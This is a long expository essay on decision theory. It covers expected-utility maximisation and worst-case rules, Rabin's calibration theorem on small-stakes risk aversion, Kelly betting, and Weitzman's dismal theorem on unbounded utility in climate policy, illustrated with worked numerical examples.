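# When Maximising Expected Utility Misleads: Badly Chosen Utility Functions and Worst-Case Analysis

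## Expected utility, worst-case rules and where a design can go wrong

Expected-utility maximisation is the standard rule in decision theory for choosing between options with uncertain results. A person who follows it gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, with higher numbers for better outcomes. She multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the largest total. For an option that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the total is

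EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u, the utility function, is the rule that turns outcomes into numbers.

Economists use expected utility to compare policies, and programmers use it to train learning systems. Control engineers use it to tune machinery, though they usually minimise a cost function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. In each field, someone must first specify the utility function u, and usually the probabilities too. They often choose a function that makes the algebra easy. The calculation then finds the best option according to that function, whether or not the function matches what anybody wants. Worst-case methods, the main alternative, judge an option by its result in the least favourable case in a stated set. They need fewer numbers, but they ignore how the option performs in the other cases.

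Suppose there are two options, and the world may be in a good state or a bad one. Option A has a payoff of 100 in the good state and -200 in the bad one. Option B has a payoff of 40 in the good state and 30 in the bad one. The designer gives the bad state a probability of 0.1 and, lacking a better utility function, uses the payoffs themselves as utilities, so expected utility equals the expected payoff.

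| | Good state (0.9) | Bad state (0.1) | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −200 | 70 | −200 | 230 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 39 | 30 | 60 |

By expected value A wins easily. By either of the last two columns B does.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

One old argument for averaging is that it gives better results in the long run. Somebody who faces this choice a thousand times, with the state drawn independently each time, will almost certainly end up richer by always taking A. But many decisions come only once, and failures can be correlated. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, give the example of a medicine with a 1% chance of working on everybody and a 99% chance of working on nobody, which a donor could buy again and again without ever saving a life.

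The theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 does not rely on repetition. It starts from a person's preferences among lotteries, which are options with a known probability for each prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions on these preferences. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if she ranks Y at least as high as X, and Z at least as high as Y, she ranks Z at least as high as X. Someone who violates this may pay a little for each of a series of swaps and end up with what she had at the start. Continuity requires that whenever Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y. This rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Many people who say they would never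 risk death for $10 still accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence requires that a preference between X and Y stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third prize.

A person's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and origin. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change any preference, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

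Continuity also provides a way to measure the utility function. Suppose the loss of 200 has a utility of 0 and the gain of 100 has a utility of 1. The utility of a sure 40 is then the chance of winning 100, with a loss of 200 otherwise, that the person considers exactly as good as the sure 40. If payoffs are her utilities, she must answer 0.80, because 40 lies four-fifths of the way from −200 to 100, and for a sure 30 she must answer about 0.77. On this scale A has an expected utility of 0.90 and B of about 0.80. But if a loss of 200 would close her business, she might answer 0.92 for the sure 40 and 0.91 for the sure 30. B's expected utility would then be 0.919, while A's would still be 0.90. Both sets of answers satisfy all four conditions, and the theorem does not determine which set is hers.

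The theorem derives a utility function from preferences, whereas a designer usually writes the function first and derives choices from it. Those choices will be coherent, since anyone who maximises the expectation of any formula satisfies the axioms. But the designer needs separate evidence that the formula is the utility function of the client, the public or even the designer. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, remark that the axioms typically leave the functional form open, so choosing one takes additional inputs. Similarly, an encyclopedia.com article, *Decision Theory*, says that rational people act as if they maximised expected utility, but that the theory is a standard for assessing ways of deciding rather than a way of deciding itself.

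The same is true of the probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as known. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's preferences determine a unique probability function along with the utility function. These probabilities represent the person's own beliefs, and Savage's axioms do not make them accurate. One person may assign the bad state a probability of 0.1 and another 0.4, and both may be coherent.

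### Maximin, minimax regret and maxmin expected utility

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. When the outcomes are costs or losses, the same rule is called minimax. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950 by treating a statistical decision as a game against nature, and he thought it reasonable where a prior probability distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". In the example, A can end at −200 and B no lower than 30, so the maximin choice is B.

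Maximin uses no probabilities and only the order of the utilities, whereas expected utility also depends on the distances between them. For example, an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble becomes the better one. A change that preserves the order cannot alter a maximin choice, so a designer who knows that losing 200 is worse than gaining 30, but has no idea how much worse, can still apply the rule. For the same reason, maximin would still choose B if A's bad outcome were a gain of 29, and many objections to worst-case rules start from cases like this.

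Savage suggested a different criterion, minimax regret, in the early 1950s. It means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where an option's regret in a state is its shortfall from the best payoff in that state. In the good state the best payoff is 100, so A's regret is 0 and B's is 60. In the bad state the best payoff is 30, so B's regret is 0 and A's is 230. Minimax regret therefore selects B, as maximin does, but its choice also depends on how far B falls short in the good state. If A's payoff in the good state were 300, B's largest regret would rise to 260 and minimax regret would select A, while maximin would still select B.

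Both rules ignore anything the designer knows about the probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule for partial knowledge, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People tend to be indifferent between betting on black and on red from either urn, but they prefer any bet on the first urn to any bet on the second. No single probability can explain this, because indifference between the colours in the second urn implies a probability of one half for each, which would make its bets as good as those on the first. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that the person has too little information to form one probability distribution, so considers a set of them and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the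 set. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, is to choose the option for which this lowest value is highest.

Like von Neumann and Morgenstern, they derived the rule from conditions on preferences. They required independence only when both options are mixed with something that pays the same in every state, because mixing in anything else may work as a hedge. They added uncertainty aversion, the condition that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Preferences that meet these conditions and the usual remaining ones correspond to some utility function and some set of distributions.

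If the designer in the example trusts only that the probability of the bad state is between 0.05 and 0.15, the lowest expected value is 55 for A and 38.5 for B, so A is still the choice. If the range is 0.05 to 0.30 instead, the minima are 10 and 37, which favours B. Choosing the option with the higher minimum is equivalent to maximising expected utility when the range is a single number, and to maximin when the range is 0 to 1. On the wider range, A is better under some distributions and B under others, so neither is "objectively rational" in the sense that *Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses, which requires a choice to do at least as well under every distribution in the set. B is the "subjectively rational" choice because its minimum is higher.

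A hard boundary at 0.15 or 0.30 is somewhat artificial. Hansen and Sargent work with a softer version, in which the minimum runs over all distributions but a penalty grows with their distance from the designer's best estimate. If relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, sets the distance, the value of an option comes to

−ξ log [p₁exp(−u₁/ξ) + … + pₙexp(−uₙ/ξ)]

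where p₁, …, pₙ are the best estimates, u₁, …, uₙ the utilities in each state, and ξ a number that sets how heavy the penalty is. With ξ at 500, A is worth about 60 and B about 39. With ξ at 100, A falls to about −7 and B hardly moves. The calculation amounts to averaging under tilted odds: the distribution that attains the minimum for A gives the bad state a probability of 0.17 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

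So these methods also need inputs. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem guarantees that a set of distributions exists for anyone with the right sort of preferences, but it doesn't show that the range 0.05 to 0.30 is the right one, just as the older theorem doesn't show that payoffs are utilities. Hansen and Sargent make the same point about the penalty. A designer who moves from expected utility to a worst-case method exchanges one set of assumptions for another, which is worthwhile only if the new assumptions are easier to get right or do less damage when wrong.

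### Wrong utilities, wrong probabilities and flattering estimates

A's lead of 31 points can disappear for quite different reasons.

The utility function may be wrong. A's expected value is 90 minus a tenth of the loss, so it drops to B's 39 if the loss is really as bad as −510. The payoff table could be exact about the money and still understate how bad the loss is, for instance if losing 200 breaches a loan agreement or injures someone. It could also be wrong to treat every unit of money as equally valuable. Someone who owns 250, and whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, would value A the same as a sure gain of about 38 and B the same as about 39, so she would take B. If she owned 1,000, she would take A. More data on how often the bad state occurs would not expose these mistakes, because they are about how much the outcomes matter.

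The probabilities, or the model that produced them, may be wrong. With the given payoffs, A and B tie when the probability p of the bad state is about 0.21 (100 − 300p = 40 − 10p). An estimate of 0.1 from ten observations could easily be off by that much. Hansen and Sargent distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the decision-maker does not know how much weight to give each of several models, and from misspecification in a narrow sense, where the models themselves are flawed in unknown ways. The last is the hardest to guard against. For example, varying p between the two listed states cannot reveal a third state missing from the table. If that state has a probability of 0.04, taken from the good state, and A loses 1,000 in it while B still pays 30, then with p still at 0.1, A is worth 26 and B 38.6.

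Even if the estimates are unbiased but noisy, the maximiser will still go wrong by choosing the option with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. If ten designs are all really worth 39, and an analyst's unbiased estimates have a standard deviation of 20, the highest estimate will be about 70 on average. A's score in the table is what one would expect from the highest estimate among ten options no better than B. This is the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows, so a more thorough search leads to a larger overestimate of the chosen option's value.

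### Correcting the inputs and keeping the rule

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the fault in every case lay with an input, which is no reason to adopt a different rule. If the loss is worse than 510, the rule selects B once the right number is used. If the bad state has a probability of 0.25, A is worth 25 and B 37.5, and the rule again selects B. If the estimates are noisy, the decision-maker can adjust them for the noise before comparing them. Defenders can add that maximin would select B even if the bad state had a probability of one in a million.

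Carlsmith and Balasubramanian acknowledge that the rule leaves much to the user. A cellist must judge for herself what a late practice session is worth and how likely it is to anger the neighbours. The rule requires only that her answers be consistent. If they conflict, she must revise some of them, and she decides which. They also argue that averaging over outcomes is right even for a single choice. Suppose a thousand people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save one of them, picked at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The gamble will probably save nobody, but it raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, so all thousand would want the rescuer to take it.

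Defenders of expected utility use the same strategy of correction against the best-known objection to the independence axiom, which the economist Maurice Allais raised in 1953. In one version, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. No utility function for money fits both choices. Defenders answer that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, and that listing it separately in the table removes the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that if redescribing the outcomes is always permissible, any pattern of choice can count as maximising expected utility, and the theory is no longer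 a standard that anyone could fail to meet.

A subtler version of the defence is that worst-case choosers are maximising expected utility anyway. A maximiser who put the probability of the bad state above 0.21 would also choose B. Hansen and Sargent show that, under fairly broad conditions, the robust decision is also the best decision for one particular "worst-case prior". The defender can then argue that a chooser who believes this prior should say so and maximise, and that one who does not is acting on odds she rejects. Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the prior, but they treat it as a device for finding a decision that holds up under a range of beliefs, not as a confident statement of belief. It depends on the utility function and the constraints of the problem, which a belief about the world should not. They also warn that attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies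 that do poorly in normal conditions.

The reply is logically sound. With the right utilities and probabilities, there is no reason to do anything but maximise. But somebody has to find the error in the numbers first, and the calculation doesn't reveal it. A's calculated score is 70 whether the true loss is 200 or 2,000. Expected-utility theory can treat gathering evidence as another option with its own expected utility, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on the choice. When the evidence isn't free, its value has to be calculated from the numbers already in the table. A designer who could learn the state before choosing would take A in the good state and B in the bad one, for an expected value of 93. On the original figures that is 23 more than A alone, so she should give up no more than 23 to get the forecast. If the loss is really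 510, A and B are each worth 39 and the forecast is worth 54, so the error that makes A look attractive also makes the forecast look less than half as valuable as it is.

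## Utility functions for money that imply absurd bets

One way to find errors in a utility function is to check what it recommends when the right answer is obvious. Economists usually assume that utility for money is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. This could explain why somebody might refuse a gamble with a positive average payoff, since the dollars she could lose are worth more to her than the dollars she could win. Matthew Rabin (2000) showed in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* that this explanation fails badly for small bets. Many people would turn down a 50–50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11. But an expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function who turns it down at every level of wealth must also turn down a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $1 billion.

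### From an $11 prize to an unlimited one

Write u(w) for the utility of having wealth w. Refusing the small bet means that ½u(w + 11) + ½u(w − 10) is no greater than u(w), or

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 10).

So the next 11 dollars are worth no more to her than the last 10. Marginal utility, u′(w), is the rate at which utility rises with wealth, and under concavity it never increases. The 11 dollars gained are therefore worth at least 11u′(w + 11), and the 10 dollars lost at most 10u′(w − 10). Putting both into the inequality gives

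u′(w + 11) ≤ (10/11) u′(w − 10).

These two wealth levels are $21 apart. Since she refuses the bet at every wealth level, the same step applies repeatedly, and with each additional $21 her marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its previous value. Over $2,100, it falls to less than 1/13,000 of its starting value.

Now consider a gain of any size G. The first $21 of it is worth at most 21u′(w), the next $21 at most 10/11 of that, and so on, which makes a geometric series with a finite sum:

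u(w + G) − u(w) ≤ 21u′(w)[1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …] = 231u′(w).

With each further $21 she loses, the drop in her utility grows by at least the same factor, 11/10. The first $21 lowers her utility by at least 21u′(w), and eight such losses lower it by at least about 240u′(w) in total, which is more than any gain can raise it. So she refuses every 50–50 bet that could lose her $168. Cox and Sadiraj's *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* gives this derivation for a bet ten times as large.

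Getting down to $100 takes slightly finer steps. Let r be the utility of the last $10 she owns, u(w) − u(w − 10). Her refusal at w means that the first $11 of any gain is worth at most r. Her refusal at w + 11 means that the next $11 is worth no more than the $10 just below it, which is at most 10/11 of the first $11. The blocks keep shrinking at that rate, so no gain is worth more than 11r. On the other side, the first two $10 losses cost at least r each. Her refusal at w − 20 means that the third costs at least as much as the $11 just above it, which is worth at least 1.1r. In general each $10 lost costs at least 1.1 times the $10 two steps earlier, and a loss of $100 costs at least

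2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r.

That is more than 11r, so no prize is large enough.

Rabin's theorem assumes nothing about the utility function except that it is increasing and concave, and he gives many other examples:

| Always refuses a 50–50 bet to | Must also refuse a 50–50 bet to |
|---|---|
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
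| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $10,000 or gain $12,500 | lose $60,000 or gain any sum |

Rabin also showed that absurd refusals follow when a person turns down the small bet only over a limited range of wealth, which matters because few people know what they would do as billionaires. Suppose a person refuses a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. Even if her utility is linear above that level, at a wealth of $340,000 she will refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. Her marginal utility has fallen so far by $350,000 that further money adds little utility, even if marginal utility stops falling there. If she refuses to risk $100 for $125 below a wealth of $100,000, then at $90,000 she will refuse to risk $600 for $36 billion. As the statistician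 Andrew Gelman points out in *Loss aversion etc*, the result depends on her refusing the same bet over a wide range of wealth, whatever the exact formula for utility.

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a colleague who refused a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200 but was willing to take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet throughout the relevant range of wealth must also refuse the hundred. Yet the hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson thought the colleague was wrong to ignore this small chance of a loss. Rabin replies that the chance is plainly negligible and that the problem is the utility function needed to explain the single refusal. Under that function, the colleague would value a dollar about 8 × 10²⁰ times as much if he were $10,000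 poorer.

### Wealth, income and the reference point

Cox and Sadiraj accept the mathematics but deny that it refutes expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't specify what the prizes are. If the prizes are final levels of wealth, the absurd conclusions follow. But if they are changes in wealth, which Cox and Sadiraj call income, refusing a bet at every wealth level constrains the utility function no more than refusing it at one, so the geometric series doesn't arise. They give an example in which the utility of an income y is y to the power 0.9 when y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 below that. Someone with this function always refuses to risk $100 for $110, but she will risk $1,680 for $3,412 and $10,000 for $24,760. Auction theorists already use utility of income routinely.

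They also argue that if Rabin's reasoning is a problem for expected utility, it is a problem for other theories too. Suppose that for every x above 100, a person prefers a sure $x to an even chance of $(x − 100) or $(x + 110). Every outcome is a gain, but by the same steps she must prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any other sum, however large. This result also holds when utility is defined over income. A slightly different premise gives the same result for prospect theory, the account of how people choose under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

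Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, answers that utility of income is a form of reference dependence, one of the main ways prospect theory departs from expected utility. A person's initial wealth is fixed, so subtracting it from every outcome changes nothing, but her reference point, the level from which she counts gains and losses, can change between choices even when the final amounts don't. Suppose she counts losses double, which is about what experimenters find. If she is given $10 and then offered a 50–50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11, she refuses. If she is instead offered a choice between a sure $10 and an even chance of $0 or $21, she gambles, although the final amounts are the same. Wakker calls this kind of dependence irrational, and adds that if outcomes may be redescribed so freely, a dollar's value could equally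 depend on whether it is in the left hand or the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection to redescribing outcomes in the Allais case also applies here.

Wakker objects to the premise of Cox and Sadiraj's argument about prospect theory, which is that people prefer a sure $x to an even chance of $(x − 75) or $(x + 110) however large x is. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, people would start to gamble once x reached about $175. Rabin's premise is easier to believe. In an earlier paper, *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2001), Cox and Sadiraj had objected that nobody could test one person at every wealth level, though they allowed that comparing people of different wealth would be a reasonable substitute. Wakker relies on that comparison, arguing that because most people refuse the $11 bet at all common levels of wealth, a typical person would probably still refuse it if she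 were somewhat richer.

A 2019 experiment at Erasmus University Rotterdam tried to separate the possible causes of people's refusal of small bets. Of 77 students, 88% turned down a 50–50 bet to gain €11 or lose €10. The experimenters then measured how heavily each student weighted the probabilities of gains and losses, and changed the odds to compensate, but 87% still refused. They also found that the students' utility was linear for amounts of this size, so concavity explained none of the refusals. They then described the same final amounts in two ways. 78% of the students played safe when they received a payment first and could then lose €10 of it, compared with 62% when they chose between a sure €10 and a gamble with no loss.

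The experimenters conclude that reference dependence, in the form of loss aversion, is the only cause of Rabin's paradox. The difference between 78% and 62% is good evidence that the reference point matters, because no function of final wealth can produce it. But a majority still played safe with no loss in view, so the evidence that loss aversion is the only cause is weaker. The experimenters attribute this remaining caution to people underweighting the probability of a gain. In their 2001 paper, Cox and Sadiraj cite a similar result from Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which 81% of 175 people chose cautiously among small lotteries that contained no losses.

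Loss aversion alone may not explain why people refuse small bets either. If a person's income and house price already vary by thousands of dollars, and she considers a small bet together with those risks, losing $10 will rarely turn an overall gain into an overall loss. According to *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020), theories that explain why people refuse a small bet considered alone may fail to explain it once these other risks are counted. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) takes up the usual remedy, which is to assume that people judge each bet in isolation. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) presents a newer model in which the penalty on losses falls as the stakes rise, so a person would refuse the $11 bet but accept larger versions of it.

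### Choosing a function for a cautious client

These theories all describe what people do. Someone choosing a utility function for a pension fund or an insurer wants to know what to recommend, and for that purpose it hardly matters which theory is right. Suppose a client says that at any wealth she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but that she would gladly accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1 million. No concave function of wealth fits both answers, so she has to give one up. She loses less by giving up the first. Refusing that bet spares her a loss of at most $100 and forgoes $5 on average, whereas using a function that fits the refusal means turning down bets that could win her a fortune. Wakker says in a footnote that there are good reasons to think rational behaviour should be close to risk neutral for moderate stakes, which means that utility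 should be nearly linear over small amounts.

The danger is greatest when a function is chosen for easy algebra. Exponential utility, u(w) = −exp(−aw), is popular because a person's attitude to a given bet is the same at every level of wealth, and a single number, a, sets how cautious they are. But the first property makes Rabin's premise true by construction. If a designer picks a so that the client is just indifferent to the $10/$11 bet, a is about 0.0091, and maximising expected utility then means refusing any 50–50 bet that could lose $77, whatever the possible gain. Rabin mentions a similar case that Bengt Hansson published in 1988. Someone with exponential utility who is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 will prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 38% chance of winning, however large the prize. Logarithmic utility does not have this problem, because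 someone with it refuses the $10/$11 bet only when their wealth is below $110.

The previous section's method of asking which gamble is as good as a sure amount can give the wrong number for any of these formulas. Wakker argues that much of the caution people show in such questions comes from aversion to losses, and that an analyst who assumes expected utility will mistake it for curvature in the utility of wealth. Questions about small amounts are the least reliable, because the true curvature is smallest there. It is better to ask about stakes similar in size to those in the decision, and then to check the fitted function on a few much larger and much smaller bets.

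Sometimes the refusal is sensible and the payoff table leaves out a consequence of losing. Radford Neal, commenting on Gelman's post, says that losing $10 might leave him without cash for lunch and send him on a detour to the bank, which would take time worth much more than a dollar to him. In that case the designer should include the detour in the bad outcome. Making the whole utility function more concave would also change how it values sums as large as a million dollars, which the detour has no bearing on.

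### Linear utility and the Kelly rule

Near-linear utility suits bets that are small relative to the person's wealth, but making utility linear for bets of every size leads to taking too much risk on large ones.

Suppose a person with $100 can make ten bets in a row, staking any amount up to her whole wealth on each. Each bet has a 51% chance of doubling her stake and a 49% chance of losing it. A stake of b raises her expected wealth by 0.02b, so if her utility is linear in money, she should stake everything every time. Her expected wealth after ten bets is then $100 × 1.02¹⁰, or about $122. But she ends with $102,400 only if she wins all ten, which has a probability of 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%, and otherwise she ends with nothing.

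With logarithmic utility, she would stake the fraction f of her wealth that maximises 0.51 log(1 + f) + 0.49 log(1 − f). Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so she would stake 2% of her wealth each time.

| After ten bets, starting from $100 | Stakes everything | Stakes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | $121.90 | $100.40 |
| Chance of ruin | 99.88% | 0 |
| Wealth if all ten win | $102,400 | $121.90 |
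| Wealth if all ten lose | $0 | $81.70 |

She never stakes everything under logarithmic utility, because her utility falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero. But her typical wealth grows slowly, taking about 3,500 bets to double.

For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning above one half, the stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth. Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly rule, after J. L. Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). Kelly imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games early, over a noisy wire, and can still bet at the original odds. Staking everything would maximise the gambler's expected capital, but doing so indefinitely would bankrupt him with probability one. Kelly looked for the fixed fraction that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. He proved that in an endless game, a gambler who stakes this fraction will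 eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

Kelly says the logarithm appears only because it turns repeated multiplication into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies, so he is not arguing that money has logarithmic utility. He concedes that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. Someone more cautious than the logarithm implies should stake less. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* puts these attitudes to risk in a single family of power functions, with linear utility at one setting, the logarithm at another and the worst-case rule as a limit. On the 51% bet, a gambler should stake everything under linear utility, 2% of their money under the logarithm, about 1% under −1/w and nothing in the worst-case limit.

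The Kelly rule is also sensitive to the estimated probability. If the true chance is 51% but the bettor believes it is 53%, she stakes 6%, and over 1,000 bets her typical wealth falls by about 45%. With the correct stake it would have risen by about 22%. It takes around 2,500 past results to tell the two probabilities apart with any confidence.

### Planning the whole sequence

A natural defence of linear utility is that the bettor who goes broke planned only one bet ahead. A commenter on the online forum essay *A Comment on Expected Utility Theory* argues that taking the best single bet at each step can fail, but that expected utility gives the correct answer once the model includes the whole game and the player uses backward induction, solving the last decision first and then working back. The commenter says the resulting policy approaches the Kelly rule over longer horizons.

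A person with linear utility who can reinvest all her winnings will stake everything on each of a series of favourable bets, even if she plans ahead. Suppose there are ten bets, and staking all her wealth on any one of them multiplies her expected wealth by 1.02. At the tenth bet, she does best by staking everything. At the ninth, she wants to maximise 1.02 times her expected wealth after that bet, so she stakes everything again, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier bet. In *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, Ferguson considers twenty daily bets with a two-thirds chance of winning. To maximise expected wealth over all twenty days, the bettor would stake everything every day. This multiplies her expected wealth by 315 but gives her a 99.97% chance of losing everything. Under the Kelly rule, she stakes a third of her wealth each day, which multiplies her expected wealth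 by only about 8 but roughly triples her typical wealth.

Looking ahead can even make the linear bettor bolder. Ferguson considers a repeated bet whose chance of winning is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. At first the odds look even, so a linear bettor who considers only the first bet has no reason to stake anything. If she plans for two bets, she stakes everything on the first, because a win would raise her estimated chance of winning the second to two-thirds, and she wants as much money as possible to stake on it. Her expected wealth is then 4/3 of what she started with, compared with 7/6 if she sits out the first bet. The logarithmic bettor stakes nothing until she has seen a win.

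Planning does help when an extra dollar now adds less to the final result the richer the player already is. A maximum payout has this effect. The commenter's example is a coin-flipping game in which planning reaches the maximum winnings more than 94% of the time, whereas considering only one bet at a time almost always ends with nothing. Suppose the bettor with $100 and a 51% coin can never take home more than $200 but may play as long as she likes. Staking all $100 at once gives her a 51% chance of the maximum, for an expected $102. Staking $2 at a time until she has either $200 or nothing gives her a chance of 1/(1 + (49/51)⁵⁰), about 88%, for an expected $176. The planner protects her capital because her utility function is concave, with each dollar up to $200 counting equally and any beyond that adding nothing.

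The problem also disappears if winnings cannot be reinvested. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. He should maximise his expected winnings on each bet, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. His gains add up instead of multiplying, and a bad week costs him only that week's dollar.

A bettor with logarithmic utility does not need to plan ahead. Ferguson proves that staking the Kelly fraction at each step maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, even when the odds change from bet to bet and depend on earlier results. If she knows that a near-certain win is coming tomorrow, she still has no reason to bet less today, because changing her wealth by a given percentage changes the logarithm of her final wealth by the same amount whatever she does later.

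## Climate policy and a utility function without a lower bound

The Kelly bettor, whose utility falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero, can rule out ruin by betting less. A government deciding how much to spend on cutting greenhouse gas emissions may be unable to rule out catastrophe, whatever it does. If its economists use a utility function with no lower bound, a tiny chance of catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the calculation, and expected utility may not be finite.

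### Constant relative risk aversion

The logarithm belongs to a family of functions with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

U(c) = c^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log c when α = 1.

Here c is consumption, the value of what a person uses up in a period, and α is a positive number that sets how sharply the function curves. Marginal utility is c^(−α), so if α is 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Under CRRA, a person's attitude to a bet of a given share of her consumption stays the same however much she consumes, whereas under exponential utility this is true of a bet of a given number of dollars. Economists can therefore use the same α in CRRA for a poor country and a rich one, or for one economy as it grows over two centuries. *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) calls CRRA the most widely used family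 for fitting utility functions to data. The popular values of α in climate economics are 2, which William Nordhaus uses in his DICE model of the climate and the economy, and 1, which Nicholas Stern used in his review for the British government, according to *Weitzman meets Nordhaus* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2011).

When α is 2, utility is −1/c plus a constant. If today's consumption is 1, losing half of it lowers utility by 1. Falling from a hundredth of today's level to a thousandth lowers it by 900, and a further fall to zero lowers it by an infinite amount. Utility has no lower bound for any α of 1 or more. As Ikefuji and colleagues point out, a function that approximates utility well at ordinary levels of consumption may do so badly near zero.

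John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) how fragile expected utility is under CRRA. Nordhaus summarises one of Geweke's examples in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). A forecaster believes that the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed. If he knows the mean and variance, expected utility is finite for every α. If he has to estimate both from past data, expected utility is minus infinity for every α above 1. With plenty of data, the two forecasts would be almost indistinguishable over any range of consumption that people have experienced.

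### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) applied this result to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. From 22 published studies, he made what he called crude estimates of the probability that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C (about 5%) and by more than 20°C (about 1%). His theorem depends only on the fact that nobody can determine these probabilities precisely, not on the estimates themselves.

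The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 now and C in the future, after any damage from climate change. Weitzman asks how much people would give up now for one more sure unit of consumption in the future. For a small transfer, the price is

P = β E[C^(−α)],

where β discounts future utility and E stands for the expected value. If log C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is finite:

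P = β exp(−αμ + α²s²/2).

But nobody knows the spread, s. Weitzman compares it to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, because both scale up shocks. He supposes that people start with a prior probability density proportional to s^(−m), a form that does not depend on the units of measurement, and then learn about s from n observations. After they update, the density for large s still falls only as a power, s^(−(n+m)). Averaging the normal distribution over all possible values of s gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much like the normal near its centre but has fat tails.

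To find P, they must average exp(α²s²/2) over the possible values of s. When α is 2, this is exp(2s²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ at s = 5. If n + m is 10, the power s^(−10) reduces it by a factor of only about 10 million. With more data, so that n + m is 100, the product of the two is only about 10⁻⁴⁸ at s = 5, but it grows to about 10²¹⁷ by s = 20. However many observations there are, the exponential eventually grows faster than the power shrinks, so P is infinite. This happens for any positive α, and the shape of the original distribution hardly matters.

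Weitzman doesn't believe that a society would pay an infinite price. To make the price finite, he adds a floor D, a level of consumption that amounts to death. He derives D from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of reaching it. If they value a life, or by extension a civilisation, at λ times annual consumption, then D is 1/(1 + λ) when α is 2. Estimates of λ for an individual life are around 100, which gives a floor of about 0.01. For civilisation, he suggests that λ might be 1,000 or far more. His "dismal theorem" is that P grows without limit as λ does, whatever the values of n and m.

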